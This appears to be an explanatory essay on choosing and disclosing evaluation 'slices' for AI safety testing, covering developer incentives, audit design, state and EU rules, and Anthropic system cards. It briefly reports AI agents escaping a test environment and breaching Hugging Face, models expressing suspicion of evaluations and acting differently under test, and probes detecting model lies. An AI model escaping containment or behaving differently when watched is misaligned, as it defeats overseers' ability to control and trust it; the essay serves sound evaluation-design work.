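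Adding slices also makes the developer's old observations less useful. An evaluator who tests ten slices a round and shifts a tenth of the weight each time never gives the developer more than the equivalent of 100 current observations. With 900 slices, that keeps the limit from the previous section at 0.4*B* indefinitely.

This only works if the evaluator learns about the gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest finding them through incident reports, coverage reviews and user complaints. They model complaints by assuming that users encounter every slice equally often and are more likely to complain about worse failures. Neither assumption fits slice C, which has 1% of the traffic and whose users may be in no state to complain. Adding tests is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

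### The MMLU-Pro experiment

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They analysed the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions and identified eight underlying skills. From this analysis they built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which required only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills, so improving one meant reducing another.

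When the evaluator published a fixed set of tasks, the developer specialised in the four visible skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. In an idealised case with eight equally important skills and one skill per task, this developer would reach only 71% of the best possible average score. When the evaluator drew a task at random instead, the result improved with the number of skills the developer thought might come up, and came close to the best possible if the developer considered all eight and had enough tasks of its own to practise on.

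The researchers ran the game for 200 rounds, varying the number of tasks revealed per round from 1 to 64 and ρ from 0 to 0.2. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks, while with corrections it rose at first and then fell. The total loss over 200 rounds ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7, on a scale where a perfect score in one round is 1. The total loss was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely added new ones, as many public benchmarks do.

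They also derived a rough formula for the number of tasks to reveal that best balances noise against leakage. When ρ was 0.01, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. When ρ was 0.1, the formula gave about 12 and the best number was 34, although many other numbers did nearly as well.

The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as expected under its own assumptions. Nobody trained a language model or observed a real developer, and the tasks were academic questions rather than safety tests.

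### Do the assumptions hold for safety slices?

A developer usually knows more about its model's weak slices than the evaluator does. The game uses that knowledge, but it works only if the developer believes the evaluator might test those slices. If the developer is sure that the evaluator has nobody who speaks the language in slice C, a random draw gives the developer no reason to fix C. The same is true of any slice the developer hasn't disclosed if the evaluator learns about slices only from the developer. An evaluator with its own sources, such as clinicians or incident reports, is harder to predict. A random draw gives no incentive to fix a slice that neither side has thought of.

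The developer's incentive to fix a slice also depends on how likely the slice is to be drawn. If slice C comes up 1% of the time, raising its pass rate from 80% to 100% adds 0.2 percentage points to the developer's expected score. If the evaluator oversamples C so that it comes up 10% of the time, the same improvement adds 2 points. Oversampling in a random draw can therefore strengthen the incentive to fix a weak slice, as well as measure the slice more precisely. An evaluator who considers failures in C especially serious can justify the higher probability by assigning C a social relevance greater than its share of traffic.

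The game also assumes that a developer can steer training towards some slices at the expense of others. If every improvement spread to all slices, announcing the test in advance would be harmless. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this spread depends on the type of training. The researchers got the same improvement on their test from a much smaller set of conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, even though these looked little like the test, and this training also produced better results on a broader assessment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of alignment training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI faded on tests less similar to the training material. Developers' incentives matter because they can evidently train either narrowly or broadly.

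The third assumption is that the developer cares about its average score and everyone else can tolerate noise, but many safety decisions are pass or fail. Suppose the assistant is weak in one slice out of ten, and the evaluator draws a single slice. A developer that ignored the weak slice would pass 90% of the time, and might consider that good enough. If the evaluator drew five slices, the developer would pass only half the time, but each test would reveal five times as much. Attitudes to risk also matter. Truong and colleagues review an earlier economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which hiding the scoring weights can beat the best transparent scheme when the person being assessed knows more than the assessor and dislikes risk.

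Keeping a test private can also backfire if the hidden test measures something different from the announced one. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and users with varied needs. They measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the matching users. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed this gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on three.

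One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning that mainly measured medical knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated models were stronger, so scores rose even though the models were no more useful to clinicians. The researchers set the differences between public and private versions by hand, and which benchmarks got worse depended partly on the other benchmarks in the simulation. The result is a reason to check what a hidden test measures, but it does not estimate how often hidden tests go wrong.

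### How much to keep secret

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a developer to train for it, but also harder for anyone else to check it. OpenAI could trace GPT-5.5's low score for hate to a grading error because its staff could read the cases. An outsider who saw only the score could not have. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that private evaluations can introduce biases of their own. Truong and colleagues add that an evaluator who sells services to developers might shape a hidden test to favour a client.

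They recommend keeping a test's questions and answers private while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it works. The SAT, the American university admissions test, works this way. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, partly does too, with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language. MLCommons says the practice prompts provide transparency and the hidden ones help prevent overfitting.

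But this arrangement hides only the cases, not the slices. Developers know AILuminate's 12 hazard categories and the languages it covers, so they can still concentrate on those. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of ability, arguing that a task defined precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train for, even if the test questions stay hidden.

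An evaluator who wants to hide the slices as well could publish a long list of candidates with the probability of drawing each one, then draw from it after the developer has finished the model. Afterwards the evaluator could publish the drawn slices, the number of cases and some transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that sharing data on a representative subset of tasks lets others look for problems while the evaluator keeps a held-out set.

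The public would still wait a long time for some results. If the evaluator drew ten of 900 slices each week with equal probability, slice C would come up about once every 90 weeks. That is too rare for a slice in which the assistant is known to fail one suicidal person in five. The evaluator could instead announce that it will test C every week with new cases, and draw the other slices at random. The developer would then train for C, which is what the evaluator wants in this case.

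## Setting rules for who chooses the slices and what is disclosed

A developer usually knows the most about where its model is weak, and it has the most to gain from hiding those weaknesses. Fair testing rules therefore need to use the developer's knowledge without letting the developer decide what the public sees. The developer and the evaluator can commit to a list of slices before testing, then publish enough about each slice for readers to check the result.

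### Fix the slices and pass limits first

The evaluator first writes down each slice's definition and pass limit, the grading instructions, the planned number of cases and the exact version of the model under test. An outside body keeps a dated copy. If the developer later wants to drop slice C, the imaginary assistant's self-harm conversations in a rarely supported language, it has to do so openly.

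The choice of fairness standard matters as much as the choice of slices, because without an agreed standard two auditors can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The tool's developer replied that it met a different standard, calibration, under which a given risk score means the same thing for every group.

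A pass limit also needs a rule for uncertain results. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that its AI research was progressing 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The threshold was 2, and Anthropic judged that the model hadn't reached it. The blogger thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate can't rule out a value above 2. A rule written beforehand, such as "the whole interval must be below the limit", would have determined whether this result passed.

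An evaluator who fixes everything early can't follow up on surprises. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can explore freely on separate cases before writing the list, then label anything that turns up later as an unplanned finding and add it to the next test. Deciding publicly how often an assistant may fail a suicidal person is harder. Few existing tests offer a precedent. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found a principled justification for severity levels in only 14.

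### Combine slices from three sources

A public body or industry group prescribes some of the slices, so that readers can compare developers on the same ones. The evaluator adds others and keeps them private until after the test, which gives the developer a reason to fix any weakness that might be tested. The developer then proposes more, drawing on the complaints it receives and its usage data. It may add or split slices but not remove or merge them.

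This combination draws on what both insiders and outsiders can see. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see failures that don't appear in controlled tests. Yu and colleagues suggest a portal where outsiders could submit new failures. It would credit contributors and keep a record of each version of the test.

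A developer could abuse its right to add slices by proposing many easy ones. The imaginary assistant's simple average failure rate across the three slices is 7.4%, but adding 17 slices on which it fails 0.1% of the time would lower that average to 1.2%. The evaluator should therefore report each slice separately and never publish a simple average. The developer should also pay for the extra cases, so that its additions don't reduce the number of cases in slice C.

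Some prescribed slices won't suit every product. A developer whose assistant doesn't offer medical advice may reasonably object to a medical slice. But the evaluator should decide whether to grant an exemption and publish the reason, so that developers can't remove a slice just by calling it inapplicable.

### Keep part of the test private

A mathematical argument supports keeping some of the evaluator's knowledge private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives an auditor different answers from the ones it gives users. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they look like those of a real model doing the company's task.

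Let *F* be the set of models that would pass as fair, and *H*ₐ the set of models that the auditor would find plausible. If the company knows *H*ₐ, it can always choose a model *h*ₘ that belongs to both:

*h*ₘ ∈ *H*ₐ ∩ *F*

The proof relies on at least one model belonging to both sets. Otherwise, the auditor would already know that the company was unfair and wouldn't need an audit. A company that knows both sets can find such a model, show it to the auditor and keep using another one for the public.

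Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor privately collect examples with known correct answers. The company then has to guess which false answers will look plausible, and the auditor can catch the company if its answers differ too much from the known ones. In their model, however, the probability of catching the company falls to zero if the answers the auditor expects would already look fair.

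The defence is weaker still in safety testing. A company that fakes fairness has to make some correct decisions incorrect, which an evaluator can detect by checking them against known answers. But a developer that fakes a safe response to a suicidal user produces the response the evaluator hopes to see. The evaluator therefore also has to hide which conversations are tests, for example by sending them one at a time from ordinary accounts.

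A system may behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists, which drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Language models can also react to tests without being instructed to. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of an evaluation more often than those from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

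If the slices are kept private, outsiders cannot check them before the test. The evaluator should publish them afterwards, even though it will then need new ones for the next round.

### Let the evaluator draw the cases

Once the list is final, the evaluator draws cases at random from the full pool of available conversations. If the developer supplies the sample, it can change the result without changing the slice's definition. For example, the imaginary assistant fails 20 of every 100 conversations in slice C. A developer that had already run the model could delete 12 of those failures, leaving eight failures in 88 conversations. The measured failure rate would be 9.1%, just below the 10% limit, and the slice's traffic share would fall only from 1% to about 0.88%.

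The developer can make such deletions detectable by giving the evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of the pool before finishing the model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone edits them. The evaluator can't use it to detect conversations that the developer left out from the start, such as those from business accounts, so the developer also has to disclose how many of each type it left out.

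The evaluator still has to find slice C within the pool, and a careless search can make a weak slice look safe. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of slice C's conversations but also includes 1% of all the others. In a pool of 100,000, it would return 900 conversations from slice C and 990 from outside it. Because the assistant rarely fails on the others, including them would lower the measured failure rate to about 9.6%, and slice C would pass. Someone therefore has to check that each sampled conversation fits the slice's definition, preferably without seeing the assistant's response. This takes staff time and requires access to private conversations.

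### Require enough cases and record every run

Requiring a minimum number of cases makes a slice less likely to pass by luck. The right number depends on the pass limit and on how confident the evaluator wants to be. If the limit is a 10% failure rate, the model has to pass 29 random cases from the slice without a failure before the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 10%. With 100 cases, up to four failures give the same confidence. A slice with too few cases should be reported as "not established", never as a pass.

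This standard is hard to meet. A slice with a true failure rate of 5%, half the limit, would produce four or fewer failures in 100 cases only about 44% of the time. The evaluator can make such a slice more likely to pass by testing more cases, but should choose the number beforehand or use a method that allows early stopping.

The evaluator also needs to record each run before it starts, including runs that fail for technical reasons. Otherwise the developer could repeat a test until it got a lucky result. This rule mostly adds administrative work, and it should apply only to the final version of the model so that engineers can still test earlier versions freely.

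### Publish enough to check the result

The published report should let readers recalculate the main figures and notice when a slice disappears. Each item has a use and a cost.

| What to publish | How readers can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slice definitions, pass limits and who proposed each slice | Repeat the test with new cases | Developers can train for the slice |
| Traffic shares, with their source and date | Recalculate the overall failure rate | Competitors learn how people use the product |
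| Numbers of cases and failures | Calculate the margin of error | Small slices may need privacy protection |
| Models whose failures supplied the cases | Look for bias against those models | Record-keeping for every case |
| Exclusions, with numbers and reasons | Calculate their largest possible effect | Staff time |
| Retired, merged or redefined slices | Compare the report with earlier ones | One last run of the old version |
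| Challenging and representative results | Judge both severity and frequency in use | Two sets of test cases |

An entry for slice C might show that the evaluator proposed it, that it makes up 1% of traffic, and that the assistant failed 60 of 300 random cases. The failure rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 25%, so it exceeds the slice's 10% limit. The report would give this result next to the assistant's estimated overall rate of 394 failures per 100,000 requests, 200 of them from slice C.

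Results from challenging tests and representative tests need different labels as well as different columns. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, since it describes only the prompts in the test. They also recommend that every benchmark list its known blind spots. For example, a jailbreak test that uses only single messages should state that it doesn't cover manipulation over several turns. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, they found that only 72 were explicit about their coverage.

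### How much access evaluators need

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internal calculations, and grey-box access is in between. Developers resist giving more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data, while evaluators often ask for as much as they can get.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could use and how large it was. They used probe size as their measure of computing power.

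One audit used 1,650 small models to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. When the probe was large enough, more queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, as does a slice's failure rate. An evaluator measuring slice C will therefore probably gain more from extra conversations than from seeing inside the model.

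The results were different for detecting manipulation in an audit where the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06.

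The remaining audit looked for lies by four open-weight language models. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts with no internal data averaged 0.90 on the same scale, while probes trained on only 100 transcripts and a single internal layer averaged 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and the layer, the average was 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the type of lie the probes had been trained on to 0.67 on new types.

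Legal requirements shouldn't be based on the exact numbers, because the first two audits used tiny models with five inputs, but the results suggest that negotiators can sometimes trade one resource for another. If a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals, the evaluator might accept more queries instead when measuring failure rates, but not when checking whether the answers are genuine.

Access also depends on who sets an investigation's scope. Goyal and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

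Readers need to know about such limits to judge a clean result. Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", a standard format for reporting evaluations that includes the level and type of access. For a test of weak slices, the card could also include who chose the slices and whether the evaluator drew from the full pool.

### What current rules require

Current rules deal more with whether developers test their models than with who selects the slices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise those assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer still chooses the tests, and the law doesn't require it to publish each slice's share of traffic or the slices it has retired.

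SB 53 probably wouldn't cover Slice C. The law defines catastrophic risk by the scale of a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it doesn't cover an assistant that harms people one at a time. Its reporting rules are also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A framework could include rules for choosing slices, but publishing the framework doesn't by itself show which slices a developer left out.

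Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal about weak slices will depend on their scope. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a test that omits slice C if the framework never mentioned that slice.

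The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories choose their own evaluations but must also involve independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

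Signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can reveal poor grading but probably not a rare weak slice. Five random cases from a representative test of the imaginary assistant would include one from slice C only about 5% of the time. The code doesn't set a minimum number of cases per slice or give the evaluator a right to draw from the full pool.

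Official guidance on measurement can help evaluators notice gaps in their list of slices. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a NIST report that divides monitoring after release into six categories, including security, compliance with the law, and how people interact with the system. A list that covered only harmful topics would miss problems in several of these categories, such as users trusting a wrong answer too readily.

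### Privacy, hazardous content, cost and bias

Drawing from the full pool can expose private conversations. The evaluator can reduce this risk by running its software on the developer's computers and taking away only the results. Reviewers still have to read some conversations to find grading errors, but a few vetted reviewers could do this on the developer's computers after software has removed names and other identifying details. Some risk remains because a conversation about self-harm can identify someone without giving a name.

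Publishing results for very small slices can also identify people or organisations. The developer could give a range instead of an exact traffic share, but this would make the overall failure rate less precise. If the report stated only that slice C made up between 0.5% and 2% of traffic, a reader could calculate that the assistant's overall failure rate was between about 0.29% and 0.59%. The 20% failure rate within slice C would not change.

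A detailed report on a hazardous topic could help an attacker. An evaluator who finds that a model gives useful advice on one step of making a biological weapon shouldn't publish the prompts or even a precise definition of the slice. The public report can give the broad category, the number of cases and the result, while a public body receives the rest. If the result would direct attackers to a weakness, the evaluator can delay publication until a fixed date, since an open-ended delay would let the developer suppress the finding.

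The procedure takes a lot of grading time. Suppose the list contains 40 slices with 100 cases each, and the evaluator also tests 1,000 representative cases. If grading takes three minutes per case, the 5,000 cases take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one full-time grader. That is nearly as long as the seven weeks between two recent Anthropic releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated September 22, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9.

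A larger team could grade faster, and automated graders could do much of the grading if people checked a sample. Evaluators could run the full procedure once a year and give each new model a shorter test covering the prescribed slices and any that failed last time. Smaller developers could share the cost of a common set of prescribed slices, though they would still need to look for weaknesses specific to their products.

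Outside evaluators have biases too. An evaluator that campaigns against a developer might choose only slices that make its model look bad, while one that hopes for repeat business might avoid those slices. The right to add slices partly protects the developer from a hostile evaluator, and the representative results let readers compare a bad slice with the model's overall performance. Neither protects the public from an evaluator that favors the developer. To reduce that risk, a public body should appoint the evaluator and prescribe some of the slices, and the evaluator should publish its reason for each slice it added.

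### Checking Anthropic's recent system cards

Anthropic's latest card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested that model before release. Outside testing is valuable, but readers need to know who chose the tests and which version the testers received. thezvi notes that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

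Writing about the safeguards chapter, thezvi reports that some measures slipped noticeably, although most scores remain very high. He suspects that the model is often right where the grading instructions mark it wrong, which would mean that some of the decline isn't real. To settle this, a reader would need the number of cases behind each score and some of the graded responses.

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card has a paragraph on safeguards that covers many of the same concerns. The table applies the disclosure list to that paragraph. "None" means a reader has to look for the item in the full chapter, not that Anthropic withheld it.

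| Item | In the summary paragraph |
|---|---|
| Slice definitions | Category names, such as "tracking and surveillance" |
| Pass limits | None; comparisons with Claude Opus 5 |
| Who proposed each slice | None; Anthropic describes the tests as its standard evaluations |
| Traffic shares | None |
| Numbers of cases and failures | None; one decline is "within the margin of error" |
| Models used to select cases | None |
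| Exclusions | None |
| Retired or changed slices | None |
| Challenging and representative results | Single-turn and multi-turn results, with no estimate for ordinary use |

The paragraph discloses some bad news. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. Readers can therefore tell which categories to look up first, but not how large the changes were or how many users they might affect.

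A report needs to state whether each result applies to the model or to the product, because their safeguards can differ. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaved in coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the complete product may be safer than the results suggest. In the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It said it had largely dealt with this and some child safety problems by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions for its own chat product. Another company's product built on the same model wouldn't automatically have those instructions, so it may be less safe than Anthropic's.

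In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated one of its slices, the tracking and surveillance tests, to keep up with new threats. Opus 5.5 later scored worse than Opus 5 in that category. A reader should check that Anthropic ran both models on the same version of the tests before concluding that the newer model is less safe there.
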